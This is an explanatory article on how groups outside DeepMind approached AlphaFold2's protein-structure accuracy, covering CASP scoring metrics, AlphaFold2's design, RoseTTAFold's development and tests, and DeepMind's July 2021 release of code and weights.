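# How groups outside DeepMind caught up with AlphaFold2 through RoseTTAFold, ColabFold, OpenFold and ESMFold

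## What AlphaFold2 showed in 2020 and how predictions are scored

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Protein structure prediction computes that shape from the amino-acid sequence, without growing a crystal or freezing a sample for an electron microscope. In 2020 DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London, entered AlphaFold2 in the field's blind test and beat every other group by a record margin. DeepMind published the full method seven and a half months later. Over roughly two years, university laboratories and companies built systems that came near AlphaFold2's accuracy, found ways to run it with less computing, retrained it or replaced one of its main inputs.

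### From sequence to shape

Determining a single protein structure by experiment can take years. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), the post that announced the result, lists about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimentally determined structures, compared with 180 million known protein sequences. Cyrus Levinthal estimated in 1969 that a typical protein has some 10^300 possible conformations, which is far too many to try one by one, so a program needs hints about which parts of the chain end up next to each other.

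A protein's evolutionary relatives can help show which of its amino acids, or residues, sit close together in the fold. Most proteins have relatives in other organisms, and a program can search sequence databases for them and line them up in a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), with one row per relative and one column per position. Suppose a negatively charged residue sits against a positively charged one, and their attraction helps hold the fold together. If a mutation flips the first charge, selection favours a matching flip in the second. Across many relatives, the two columns then change together, even when the two positions are far apart along the chain. *AlphaFold 2 is here*, a July 2021 blog post, gives this example and adds that real cases are rarely so clear-cut.

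The hint is weaker when a protein has few known relatives. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) found in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, the paper that described the system, that accuracy drops substantially with fewer than about 30 aligned sequences and improves little with more than about 100. They also reran AlphaFold2 on the 2020 test proteins without two large databases of sequences from environmental samples. Leaving out either one lowered the average score by less than a point on a 100-point scale, but leaving out both lowered it by 6.1 points, mostly because accuracy fell sharply on a few proteins.

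Some proteins also have a relative whose structure is already in the PDB, and a predictor can use that structure as a template. Targets with no usable template are called free-modelling targets, and before 2020 predictions were worst for these.

### Blind tests

A program may have been trained on any published structure, so a fair test needs unpublished ones. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, collects them every two years from experimentalists who have just solved a protein's structure or are about to. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues describe the procedure in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2021). The organisers send out only the proteins' sequences. Research groups have three weeks to return models, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the models with the experimental structures. The 2020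 round, CASP14, drew 97 groups. The assessors scored the targets in 96 pieces, roughly one for each domain, which is a stretch of the protein chain that folds into its own compact unit.

The assessors knew entrants only by number, and AlphaFold2 was group 427. According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, written by a research group that supplied one of the targets, the assessor Nick Grishin told an online meeting in August 2020 that group 427 had either come close to solving the problem or cheated. The research group then supplied another target, a receptor from the cell membrane of an archaeal microbe. AlphaFold2 scored around 80 out of 100 on it, and the next best groups scored around 55.

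CAMEO runs the same kind of test continuously, for automatic servers. The PDB publishes the sequences of forthcoming entries a few days before their structures. CAMEO sends these sequences to the servers in the meantime and scores their predictions once the structures are out. This gives a steady supply of targets, but Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, point out that a newly solved structure picked at random is on average easier to predict than most CASP targets. So a server that scores 80 on CAMEO has probably done less well than one that scores 80 on CASP.

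### GDT_TS, TM-score and lDDT

CASP's main score is GDT_TS, the global distance test total score. A program lays the predicted backbone over the true one as well as it can, taking one carbon atom per residue (the alpha carbon, or Cα), and counts the percentage of residues that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström (Å) is a tenth of a nanometre; a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. With P₁ for the percentage within 1 Å, and so on:

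GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

According to AlQuraishi (2020) in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, a blog post from the week after the conference, random predictions score about 20, those with the right gross fold about 50, and those with an accurate fold about 70. A model scores above 90 only when the small details are right too. Even a very good model is unlikely to score 100, because the experimental structures contain errors of their own. Kryshtafovych and colleagues put the expected limit at about 90 and count anything above it as competitive with experiment. The limit seems to be real, since *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, the overview of the 2024 round, records a small gain in single-protein accuracy between 2020 and 2022 and almost none after that. The target for groups trying to match AlphaFold2 on single proteins therefore changed little.

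Biologists more often quote the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), a typical distance between predicted and true atom positions. Because it squares the errors, one misplaced end of the chain can make it large. Suppose a prediction for a 150-residue protein places 135 residues perfectly but puts a floppy tail of 15 residues 30 Å from its true position. With the correct part superimposed, the RMSD is about 9.5 Å, which suggests a failed prediction, while GDT_TS is 90.

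The TM-score (template modelling score) also resists outliers, and it corrects for the length of the protein. For a protein of L residues, with dᵢ the distance between the predicted and true positions of residue i, it is the average

TM-score = (1/L) Σ 1 / (1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²), where d₀ = 1.24 (L − 15)^(1/3) − 1.8

computed for whichever superposition makes it largest. A residue in exactly the right place contributes 1, a residue d₀ away contributes one half, and a residue far away contributes almost nothing. For 150 residues, the cube root of 135 is 5.13, so d₀ is about 4.6 Å. If every residue is 2 Å off, each contributes 1/(1 + 0.19) and the model scores about 0.84. If every residue is 4 Å off, the score is about 0.57, a little above the 0.5 that usually marks the right overall fold. The same 4 Å error in a 400-residue protein scores about 0.77, since d₀ there is 7.2 Å.

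GDT_TS changes in steps as errors grow, while the TM-score changes smoothly. In the 150-residue protein, increasing a uniform error from 1.9 Å to 2.1 Å lowers GDT_TS from 75 to 50 but the TM-score only from 0.85 to 0.83. Real errors vary along the chain, which makes the steps less sharp, but small differences in GDT_TS still deserve some suspicion.

Both scores require superimposing the model on the true structure, which works poorly for proteins with several domains. If a model has two domains right but the hinge between them bent the wrong way, no single superposition fits both. The local distance difference test (lDDT) avoids this problem by comparing distances between atoms within each structure. For each atom, it takes the distances to atoms in other residues that lie within 15 Å in the true structure, and calculates the fraction that the model reproduces to within each of 0.5, 1, 2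 and 4 Å. The score is the average of the four fractions. A wrongly bent hinge affects only the few distances that cross it. The variant lDDT-Cα uses only alpha carbons.

AlphaFold2 also gives each residue a confidence score, pLDDT, which is its estimate of the residue's lDDT-Cα on a scale of 0 to 100. Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between predicted and actual values across 10,795 recent PDB chains. That is high enough for pLDDT to help users identify the unreliable parts of a model, and Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling high-accuracy protein structure prediction at the proteome scale*, advise against interpreting the predicted structure of regions that score below 50. Because the correlation is imperfect, pLDDT can't replace testing a model against experiment.

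### The CASP14 result

AlphaFold2's median GDT_TS at CASP14 was 92.4 over all targets and 87.0 on the free-modelling ones. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports scores above 90 for 58 of 92 domains and above 70 for 87 of them. The assessors ranked groups by adding up how far each stood above the average on each target. AlphaFold2 had 244.0 points, and the next group, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, had 90.8. AlphaFold2's median backbone error was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method, measured on the best-fitting 95% of residues. DeepMind's announcement gives about 1.6 Å for AlphaFold2 because it includes all residues. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found only four targets on which another group had a higher GDT_TS than AlphaFold2.

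DeepMind had entered as a "human" group, the category that permits manual work, and its researchers intervened on a few difficult proteins. For a viral RNA polymerase of 2,180 residues, they predicted the domains one by one and fed some of those predictions back to the network as artificial templates. In their account of the CASP14 entry, they reported that an improved version later did as well without manual help. Outsiders eventually received the automatic version and compared their own systems with it.

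### How AlphaFold2 works, in outline

At the start of a run, standard programs search the sequence databases for relatives of the protein to build the MSA, and search the PDB for templates. This step uses ordinary processors and no neural network.

The network then keeps two tables. The MSA representation has a row for each aligned sequence and a column for each residue. The pair representation has an entry for every pair of residues and comes to encode their relative positions. Forty-eight successive blocks, which DeepMind named the Evoformer, update both tables. Most updates use attention, which lets a network learn which parts of its input should exchange information.

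The most important feature of the design is that the network uses the alignment and pair tables to correct each other. If two columns of the alignment vary together, the network adds evidence to the pair table that those residues touch. That contact may imply that two other residues are also close, and the network can check the alignment for signs of this. Earlier systems first reduced the alignment to pairwise statistics, then passed information in one direction, from alignment to distances. The pair table must also be geometrically consistent. If residue A is near B and B is near C, A cannot be far from C. AlphaFold2 therefore updates its pairs in triangles, using two sides to revise the third.

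The structure module turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each residue as a small rigid body that can move independently, and starts them all at the same point. Over several rounds, it rotates and shifts each body until they form a folded chain. It also adds the side chains, the parts that differ between amino acids. The module uses a form of attention called invariant point attention, which gives the same result regardless of the whole protein's position or orientation.

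Finally, the network takes its own output as input and runs again. Jumper and colleagues call this recycling and say it markedly improves accuracy with little extra training time. Four passes through 48 blocks gave them 192 intermediate structures to follow. The network found the fold of some proteins within the first few blocks, but needed nearly the full depth for ORF8, a small coronavirus protein.

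Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips. The team first trained a network on PDB structures, used it to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences with no known structure, and kept the confident predictions. It then trained the final network from scratch on a mixture of 75% predictions and 25% PDB structures. This process, called self-distillation, raised accuracy considerably, and anyone retraining the model has to repeat it or find a way around it.

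### What outsiders had in December 2020

Very little about how AlphaFold2 worked was public after the announcement of 30 November 2020. DeepMind had posted a few paragraphs on the method and a flowchart of the network. There was also an abstract in CASP's *Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein Structure Prediction Abstract Book* (2020) and a talk of about 30 minutes at the online meeting that week. DeepMind had not released a paper, the code or the network's weights, which are the numbers a network learns in training and which let other people run it without training it themselves. Until the paper and code came out in July 2021, "the best answer we had was an image", according to *AlphaFold 2 is here*.

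Accounts differ on how much DeepMind's CASP talk revealed about AlphaFold2. Elofsson (2022), in *Protein Structure Prediction until CASP15*, credits DeepMind with "a detailed presentation of the algorithm at the CASP conference". AlQuraishi, who had built an earlier predictor, complained within days that the talk "barely resembled a methods talk". His account is the better evidence because he wrote it before the AlphaFold2 paper could influence his memory of the talk, and he recorded what he could and could not work out.

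He worked out that the system used raw alignments instead of summary statistics, that it used templates, that it was trained in one piece from alignment to coordinates, and that its final module accounted for rotation in space. From the slides, he guessed that it used a few hundred rounds of refinement, close to the actual 192. But he could not tell how the network got from pairwise distances to a first set of coordinates. He was also baffled that DeepMind used 5 to 40 graphics processors (GPUs) for hours or days on a single protein, because nothing in the design seemed to need it. The July paper probably explains part of this. At CASP14 the team ran the network repeatedly on different random samples of the alignment, and it later found that dropping the repetition made the system eight times as fast with almost no loss of accuracy.

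The talk conveyed the main ideas but didn't explain how to build the system. Baker's laboratory started building its own using five of those ideas. Data was not an obstacle, because the PDB and the sequence databases were public. DeepMind said in its announcement that it had used computing equivalent to 100 to 200 GPUs for a few weeks, which AlQuraishi called a lot by academic standards but unsurprising for such a problem.

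AlphaFold2 also showed other groups that this accuracy was possible. AlQuraishi had not expected it before the end of the decade, and he argued that most of the remaining work was now engineering rather than science. Other groups had also caught up with DeepMind before. DeepMind won the 2018 round with the first AlphaFold and explained that system in enough detail for many groups to reproduce its results. Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that by 2020 other groups had surpassed the first AlphaFold, and automatic servers did about as well as the best entries from 2018.

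### Four achievements that people call replication

The systems that followed did different things, and the word "replication" hides the differences.

In 2021, Baker's laboratory approached AlphaFold2's accuracy with its own system, RoseTTAFold, which it built with only partial knowledge of the original. Elofsson judges that RoseTTAFold was at first less accurate, but it showed how close another group could get using only the ideas behind AlphaFold2.

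Running DeepMind's weights is much easier than training a comparable model. ColabFold let anyone with a web browser run the released model, and it sped up the search for related sequences. Its predictions are as good as AlphaFold2's because it uses the same network, so ColabFold is not evidence that anyone outside DeepMind could have trained such a model.

To retrain AlphaFold2, a group takes the published design, trains new weights from scratch and checks whether the result is as accurate. OpenFold and Uni-Fold, which Elofsson calls clones, were made this way. Success shows that the published description was complete enough to work from and that the computing was affordable, but not that the group could have invented the design.

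The last achievement is to reach similar accuracy with a different design. ESMFold and OmegaFold replace the MSA with a protein language model, a network trained to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. This comes closest to a method independent of AlphaFold2, though how close is debatable. Elofsson finds both systems similar to AlphaFold2 in most other respects and notes that they do much worse on proteins with few known relatives.

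The sensible standard for claims of equal accuracy is parity, meaning the same average accuracy on the same test set, within the noise of the test. On the 87 CASP14 domains that Jumper and colleagues analysed, AlphaFold2's median error was 0.96 Å, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.16 Å, so a rival with a median error of 1.1 Å would be hard to tell apart from it on those figures alone.

How quickly other groups caught up with AlphaFold2 depends on the start date. The catch-up lag is the time from a leader's demonstration to a comparable result by an outsider. For AlphaFold2, it could be measured from 30 November 2020, when the result became known, or from 15 July 2021, when the method became known. Elofsson dates OpenFold and Uni-Fold to roughly a year after AlphaFold2's release, which is about nineteen months after the announcement.

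## RoseTTAFold, rebuilt from a conference talk

David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington came second at CASP14, far behind DeepMind. On 15 June 2021 it posted a preprint on RoseTTAFold, a new predictor that did better on the CASP14 proteins than every group except DeepMind. This was six and a half months after DeepMind announced AlphaFold2 and a month before it released its paper and code. Minkyung Baek, a postdoctoral researcher, led the work, according to the university's Institute for Protein Design (2021), which Baker heads.

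Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) recalled in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track network* that after the conference, people were asking whether anyone outside a leading deep-learning company could reach such accuracy. The Washington group had some help from a technology company, Microsoft, which gave it computing time on the Azure cloud.

### trRosetta and the first AlphaFold

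Baker's group had caught up with DeepMind once before. At CASP13, in 2018, the first AlphaFold and a rival system, Jinbo Xu's RaptorX, showed that a neural network could accurately predict how far apart two residues are, not just whether they touch. On 18 November 2019, just under a year after the CASP13 conference, *Improved protein structure prediction using predicted inter-residue orientations* (Yang, Anishchenko and colleagues, 2019) presented trRosetta, which extended this idea. Baker's group developed it with Jianyi Yang at Nankai University in Tianjin.

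trRosetta works in two stages. A convolutional network reads statistics computed from the alignment and predicts, for every pair of residues, a distance and five angles that fix how the two residues are turned relative to each other. These predictions are probabilities. For distances, the network divides the range from 2 to 20 Å into 36 bins of half an ångström and assigns a probability to each, with one more bin for pairs that are not in contact. Rosetta, the laboratory's modelling software, then converts the probabilities into an energy that is low for shapes that agree with the predictions. Starting from random shapes, it bends the chain to lower that energy. It makes 150 rough models, refines the best 50 in atomic detail and keeps the one with the lowest energy. Folding a chain by minimising an energy made from predicted distances was AlphaFold's approach, and the angles were trRosetta's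 main addition.

On the 31 free-modelling targets of CASP13, trRosetta had an average TM-score of 0.625, compared with 0.587 for AlphaFold and 0.491 for the best automatic server. It scored 0.592 when it used only its predicted distances, without the angles, so nearly all of its lead over AlphaFold came from the angles.

The comparison probably favors trRosetta. DeepMind made its predictions in 2018, before anyone had published the structures. Yang and colleagues ran theirs afterwards, using sequence databases that had since grown. They trained only on structures released before May 2018, but still warned that they might be overestimating the gap. The journal version, *Improved protein structure prediction using predicted interresidue orientations* (Yang, Anishchenko and colleagues, 2020), also stresses that the CASP predictions, unlike trRosetta's, were blind. Outsiders seem to have matched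 the first AlphaFold within a year, and perhaps slightly surpassed it.

The laboratory had used the same software to place second at CASP14, so in December 2020 Baek and her colleagues started from the best method outside DeepMind.

### Five ideas from CASP14

Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, the version that the journal Science published on 15 July 2021, list five advances that DeepMind had described at the conference:

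- AlphaFold2 reads the alignment itself. Systems such as trRosetta gave their networks a summary of it, typically a table of how strongly each pair of columns varies together, and the network could never recover what the summary left out.
- It uses attention instead of convolution. A convolution updates each cell of the residue-by-residue map from the cells around it, so a link between distant parts of the map takes many layers to form. Attention can connect residue 10 with residue 200 in one step.
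- It has two tracks, one for the alignment and one for the map of distances between residues, and information passes back and forth between them many times.
- It refines atomic coordinates with a network that respects the symmetry of space. Rotating and shifting the input coordinates rotates and shifts the output in the same way: f(Rx + t) = R f(x) + t, for any rotation R and any shift t. This property, SE(3)-equivariance, spares the network from having to learn the same fold again in every orientation.
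- Its training runs end to end. The error in the final coordinates adjusts every layer, all the way back to the input sequence. In trRosetta, training stopped at the distances and angles, and a badly folded model had no effect on the network.

AlQuraishi had also worked out several of these from the talk. Volunteer programmers such as Phil Wang began open reimplementations of AlphaFold2 from the public hints, but did not produce a trained model that could compete.

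The list was broadly right but got some of the mechanisms wrong. DeepMind later reported in its paper that the coordinate module used invariant point attention, which it had designed for the purpose. The Washington group had instead used the SE(3)-Transformer, a general-purpose network that other researchers had published in 2020.

### Building two tracks without the details

The talk had not covered how information should pass between the tracks, so the group tested various designs on small networks. One of its measures was contact accuracy. For a protein of 150 residues, this is the percentage of correct predictions among the 150 contacts that the network rates most likely between residues far apart along the chain.

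The network turns the alignment into a distance map by comparing two columns at a time. The simplest version would count how often each pair of amino acids occurs at positions i and j across the aligned sequences, giving a 21-by-21 table for the 20 amino acids and the gap. The counts spread over many cells if the positions vary independently, but concentrate in a few if they change together. RoseTTAFold does this with learned features in place of amino-acid letters, and weights some sequences more than others when it averages.

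Information also has to travel from the map back to the alignment. The group considered this the most distinctive feature of AlphaFold2's design and tried two methods. One was cross-attention, a standard technique from machine translation. In the other, the network uses its current map to compute how much each residue should influence every other residue, and applies these weights directly to the alignment. Residues that it places close together in space then exchange the most information. This second method raised contact accuracy by four percentage points over cross-attention.

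The ideas from the talk gave similar gains. Replacing summary statistics with the raw alignment added two points, and so did replacing convolution with attention, which also improved the predicted distances and angles considerably more. The group gained another two points by adapting a refinement from a published protein language model. Because related proteins in an alignment share a fold, the network pools their attention patterns. So the details DeepMind left out mattered about as much as the ideas it presented, and the group had to find them by trial and error.

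The resulting two-track network did considerably better on the CASP14 targets than the trRosetta entries that had come second.

### The third track

In AlphaFold2 as DeepMind described it, the network finishes processing the alignment and the distance map before it computes coordinates. Baek and colleagues extended this design with a third track for the backbone coordinates, so their network works on all three at the same time.

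The third track needs a first guess at the structure. A small network treats the residues as points in a graph, all connected to each other, and uses the current alignment and map to estimate positions for three backbone atoms per residue. The SE(3)-Transformer then moves the atoms, connecting each residue only to its nearest neighbours in space and using the latest information from the other tracks. The new coordinates influence the alignment and the map, and the cycle repeats in the next block. If the map contains two contacts that cannot both be true in a physical chain, the attempt to build coordinates can expose the conflict while the network is still updating the alignment and the map, whereas in a two-track network it may come to light only at the end.

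The three-track network scored higher than the two-track network on the CASP14 targets. Both used the same training data and similar attention layers and prediction procedures, so the group concluded that processing sequence, distances and coordinates together extracts more from the same input. This is decent evidence for the third track, but it does not fully separate the effect of geometry from that of network size, because the third track adds parameters and the group had already found that larger two-track networks did better.

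The third track was also less of a departure from AlphaFold2 than it seemed in June 2021. DeepMind's paper revealed that AlphaFold2 recycles its output, so structural information from one pass reaches the alignment and the map in the next. AlphaFold2 was more accurate without a permanent coordinate track, so Baek's group had evidently found one of several good ways to bring in three-dimensional information.

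### Cropped proteins and two kinds of output

Memory limits kept the group from training the three-track network on large proteins whole. A distance map has an entry for every pair of residues, so it grows with the square of the protein's length, from 67,600 entries for 260 residues to a million for 1,000. The group instead trained the network on crops, each made of two separate stretches of the chain with 260 residues in total. Using two stretches let the network learn about contacts between distant parts of a large protein.

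To predict a new protein's structure, RoseTTAFold processes many crops and averages the overlapping results. This workaround gave more accurate structures than predicting the whole protein at once. The network could process only the top 1,000 sequences of an alignment, and some alignments have more than 10,000, so the group hypothesized that cropping helped by selecting the most relevant relatives for each region.

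RoseTTAFold can turn the averaged results into a structure in two ways. In the pyRosetta version, the network outputs distances and orientations, and the Rosetta software uses them to build a complete model with side chains, much as trRosetta does. In the end-to-end version, a final SE(3)-equivariant layer directly produces coordinates for the backbone only.

The pyRosetta version was more accurate than the end-to-end version. This is a little surprising, since end-to-end training was one of the five ideas and the pyRosetta version left the last step to conventional software. Baek and colleagues attributed the gap to memory limits, which had kept them from fully optimising the end-to-end version, and to that version's omission of side chains. They expected it to become at least as accurate once they had fixed both problems.

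The crops also made it possible to predict protein complexes. Each crop has a break in the chain, so the network had learned to handle pieces that no backbone connects, and the group reasoned that it might handle two different proteins in much the same way. Although the group had trained the network only on single chains, many of its predictions for complexes of two or three proteins had TM-scores above 0.8. The usual procedure was to predict each protein separately and then dock the rigid models. RoseTTAFold predicted the proteins jointly, so they could adapt their shapes to each other, and took about 30 minutes on a GPU with 24 GB of memory.

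### Tests on CASP14 and CAMEO

The group compared average TM-scores on the CASP14 targets. Both versions of RoseTTAFold ran automatically, with no manual work on individual proteins. They clearly outscored the two-track network, the leading automatic servers and Baker's own human entry, which had ranked second overall. AlphaFold2 scored higher than all of them. (The paper counts Baker's server among the top two at CASP14, while Yang Lab's *trRosetta News* ranks it fourth among the servers. RoseTTAFold's position is the same either way, because Baker's human entry outranked every server.)

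The group tested RoseTTAFold on CASP14 targets after their structures were known. It also used those targets to compare candidate networks, which may have favoured designs that happened to suit those proteins. In blind testing on CAMEO between 15 May and 19 June 2021, RoseTTAFold outperformed every other server on 69 medium and hard targets. The preprint had reported the same ranking on the first 28.

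The CAMEO result is good evidence that the accuracy was real, but it doesn't show how close RoseTTAFold came to AlphaFold2, because DeepMind had no server in the test. The competitors included Robetta (the laboratory's own older server), IntFOLD6-TS, SWISS-MODEL, and a baseline that uses the best single template. "Hard" CAMEO targets can also be easier than the name suggests. When Yang and colleagues tested trRosetta on 131 of them, they noted that some had close templates in the PDB, and a stricter definition left only 66.

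CAMEO helps date RoseTTAFold, which was working well enough to run on a public server by 15 May 2021, five and a half months after DeepMind's announcement and a month before the preprint.

### Ten minutes on a gaming computer

The Institute for Protein Design announced that RoseTTAFold could compute a structure "in as little as ten minutes on a single gaming computer". That figure is correct for one step of the end-to-end version, when run on a protein of fewer than 400 residues with an RTX 2080, a gaming graphics card. Before that step, the search for related sequences and templates takes about an hour and a half. The more accurate pyRosetta version takes five minutes on the graphics card and another hour on 15 processor cores, for a total of a little over two and a half hours including the search.

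An ordinary laboratory could still manage that, whereas DeepMind had reported using several GPUs for days on one protein. The institute counted more than 4,500 proteins submitted to its server in the month before the Science paper, and it put the code on GitHub. DeepMind's paper came out on the same day as the Science paper and described a much faster AlphaFold2, which removed some of RoseTTAFold's advantage in computing requirements.

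### Structures that earlier models could not solve

Biologists care less about average scores than about whether a model is good enough to use. Baek and colleagues tested this on X-ray crystallography data that researchers had been unable to solve using earlier models.

A detector records how strongly a crystal scatters X-rays in each direction but not the phases of the waves, which researchers need to work out where the atoms are. In molecular replacement, they fit a similar structure into the crystal and use it to calculate approximate phases. A model with the right general fold is often not accurate enough for this.

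The group tested RoseTTAFold on four datasets that nobody had managed to solve with structures from the PDB: an enzyme from cattle, a bacterial oxidoreductase, a protein from the surface layer of a bacterium and a protein that a fungus secretes. Its models led to a solution for all four. Models from trRosetta failed on all four, so the solutions depended on RoseTTAFold's higher accuracy. Its error estimates also helped, because the researchers could give more weight to the reliable parts of each model.

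The surface-layer protein shows how large the improvement was. The PDB had a distant relative of one of its two domains and no detectable relative of the other. In the first domain, 54 residues of the relative matched the final structure to within 3 Å, with a typical error of 1.69 Å. RoseTTAFold's model matched 95 residues, with a typical error of 0.98 Å.

The group also modelled a region of the enzyme complex PI3Kγ where electron microscopy had produced only a blurred map. The best template covered 14 of the region's 167 residues. RoseTTAFold's model fitted the map and was about 3 Å off in its core, while trRosetta, given the same alignment, got the fold wrong.

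Four datasets are a small sample, but the test is hard to pass by accident because a wrong model does not normally lead to a structure that fits the data. For these proteins, an outside group had made predictions accurate enough for practical use before anyone could download AlphaFold2.

### Why AlphaFold2 was still ahead

In the June preprint, Baek and colleagues suggested that the remaining gap might have come from their hardware, which had limited the size of the networks they could try, or from DeepMind's use of more computing for each prediction. In the Science version, they also suggested differences in architecture or in the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

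Some evidence supports the hardware explanation. Larger networks did better in the group's experiments, and the group used both the crops and the 1,000-sequence limit to save memory.

The amount of computing per prediction probably explains less. The group tried to improve RoseTTAFold by feeding its predictions back in as templates and by running it on random samples of the alignment. These runs produced some better models, but the program that estimated accuracy could not reliably identify them. Repeated sampling had added almost nothing to AlphaFold2's accuracy either. Recycling may be the exception, since RoseTTAFold made its predictions in a single pass.

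Architecture and loss look like the most important of the three, judging by what the group changed in its next version. The group's list also leaves out training data. The conference talk had not enabled Baek's group to copy AlphaFold2's self-distillation.

### "Approaching" AlphaFold2

RoseTTAFold's developers reported "accuracies approaching those of DeepMind in CASP14" in their abstract and wrote in the main text that it was "still not as good as AlphaFold2". Later papers often describe the two as equals. For example, *Comprehensive assessment of protein loop modeling programs on large-scale datasets*, a benchmark of modelling software, describes RoseTTAFold's accuracy as "comparable to AlphaFold2 in CASP14".

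An error figure in the RoseTTAFold paper gives a rough idea of how far the method trailed AlphaFold2. The group modelled 693 domains of human proteins, many of them linked to disease, and more than a third of the models had a predicted lDDT above 0.8, meaning they were fairly reliable. On CASP14 targets, that level of confidence corresponded to an average backbone error of 2.6 Å. (The preprint had given 1.5 Å, from a different test set.) AlphaFold2's average error was about 1.6 Å across CASP14, including the proteins that were difficult for it. The two averages cover different sets of models, and outliers can inflate both, so the exact difference means little. But if RoseTTAFold had been as accurate as AlphaFold2, the average error of its confident models should not have been higher than AlphaFold2's overall average.

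RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold2's accuracy but did not match it. The six and a half months from AlphaFold2's announcement to the RoseTTAFold preprint is therefore only the time it took to get close.

*Exploring the World of Membrane Proteins*, a review, describes RoseTTAFold as a modification of AlphaFold2's code. This is another common mistake, and it makes RoseTTAFold look less independent than it was. The RoseTTAFold preprint came out a month before DeepMind released any code. The group took the ideas in DeepMind's talk, along with the knowledge that they worked.

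### RoseTTAFold2

In May 2023, Baker's group claimed that its new version, RoseTTAFold2, was as accurate as AlphaFold2 on single proteins and as accurate as AlphaFold-Multimer, DeepMind's version for complexes, on groups of proteins. On 30 May, boboviz (2023), a member of the laboratory's message board, quoted part of the abstract in *RosettaFold 2 released*. By then, two and a half years had passed since DeepMind announced AlphaFold2 and more than 22 months since it released the method.

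The abstract describes RoseTTAFold2 as a combination of RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold2. It keeps RoseTTAFold's three tracks and extends them over the whole network. It takes recycling during training and the loss, frame-aligned point error, from AlphaFold2. To calculate this loss, a program lines up the predicted and true structures on one residue, measures how far off all the other atoms are, and repeats this for every residue. A segment with the correct internal shape but the wrong orientation relative to the rest of the protein therefore increases the loss.

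RoseTTAFold2 also trained on structures that AlphaFold2 had predicted, a form of distillation. This makes the parity claim a less impressive sign of independence, since the first RoseTTAFold had used only what DeepMind had said in public. Anyone can check the parity claim with the code and trained weights on the Institute for Protein Design's *RoseTTAFold2* page.

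## DeepMind's release of code and weights in July 2021

On 15 July 2021, DeepMind released a full paper on AlphaFold2, along with the program and its trained weights, so other groups no longer had to reconstruct the system from a talk. The release helped nearly everyone who came afterwards. RoseTTAFold2, for example, could borrow AlphaFold2's loss function. The release also makes the catch-up harder to interpret, because nobody can know how far other groups would have got without it.

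### From promise to publication

DeepMind gave its short talk on AlphaFold2 on 1 December 2020. It promised to publish a fuller paper and make the software available to researchers, but said little else, according to *Deep Mind's AI for Protein Structure Is Coming to the Masses*, Ewen Callaway's news story for Nature, reposted by Portside. By the following July it had predicted structures for a few chosen partners, including the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative in Geneva, while everyone else waited. Baker told Callaway of "a fair amount of doom and gloom" among academics, who did not know how to keep working on a problem that DeepMind had solved without explaining how. "I felt like I lost my job at the time," said Baek.

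Baker's laboratory posted the RoseTTAFold preprint on 15 June 2021. On 18 June Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, announced that a full paper on AlphaFold2 was under review and that broad access would follow. Both papers came out on 15 July, AlphaFold2's in Nature and RoseTTAFold's in Science. On 22 July DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) opened a database of about 350,000 predicted structures.

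On 15 July, the University of Washington still presented RoseTTAFold as the open alternative. UW Medicine's press release *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all*, issued for the Science paper, contrasted the university's team, which had already shared its method, with DeepMind, but that contrast was out of date by the end of the day.

### What outsiders could run

The release included the trained weights, which Jumper and colleagues listed in the Nature paper alongside the source code and a script for making predictions. Kahn's Fortune article, *DeepMind unveils how it solved a 50-year-old scientific challenge* (2021), wrongly reported that outside scientists would have to train the network themselves before they could get useful predictions from the code. The mistake is understandable, since Hassabis's tweet on the day of the release, preserved in Fourmilab's *AlphaFold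 Methods Published, Source Code Released* (2021), mentioned open source code but not weights.

A doctoral student at Oxford soon confirmed that the program worked without any training. In *AlphaFold 2 is here*, he described running it on proteins of up to 600 residues, using a workstation graphics card with about 20 GB of memory and, separately, a server with about 300 GB of ordinary memory, though it failed on his laptop. He tested it on two proteins he expected to be difficult, withholding templates published after 2010. For a designed protein with fewer than ten sequences in its alignment, the prediction had a TM-score of 0.58, which means roughly the right fold. The prediction for the heavy chain of an antibody scored only 0.3. Nobody outside DeepMind could have made these predictions with AlphaFold2 a week earlier. He called the test "highly unrigorous", and two proteins are too few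 to estimate average accuracy.

DeepMind listed ten sets of weights in its installation instructions. Five were the models it had used at CASP14, and the other five were fine-tuned versions that also estimated the TM-score of their own predictions. DeepMind had tested the program on a rented cloud machine with one A100 data-centre GPU and 3 TB of disk space for the sequence databases. Most of that space went to the Big Fantastic Database, a public collection of 2.2 billion protein sequences sorted into 66 million families, which several CASP teams had used.

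John Jumper, who led the research, said in an article reposted by Portside that the program was also about 16 times faster than the one DeepMind had run at CASP14. Dropping the repeated runs made it eight times faster, and a new compiler accounts for at least part of the rest. Excluding the database search, a protein of 384 residues now took about a minute on one GPU, and a protein of 2,500 residues took about two hours. A university laboratory could run it, but a biologist with no technical help would have struggled to install it.

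### What was missing, and the licence

DeepMind did not release its training code or the alignments it had computed for the training proteins. OpenFold's developers therefore describe the release as "inference code". Anyone could run AlphaFold2, but a group that wanted to retrain it had to write its own training code and recompute the alignments, including those for the roughly 356,000 sequences used in self-distillation.

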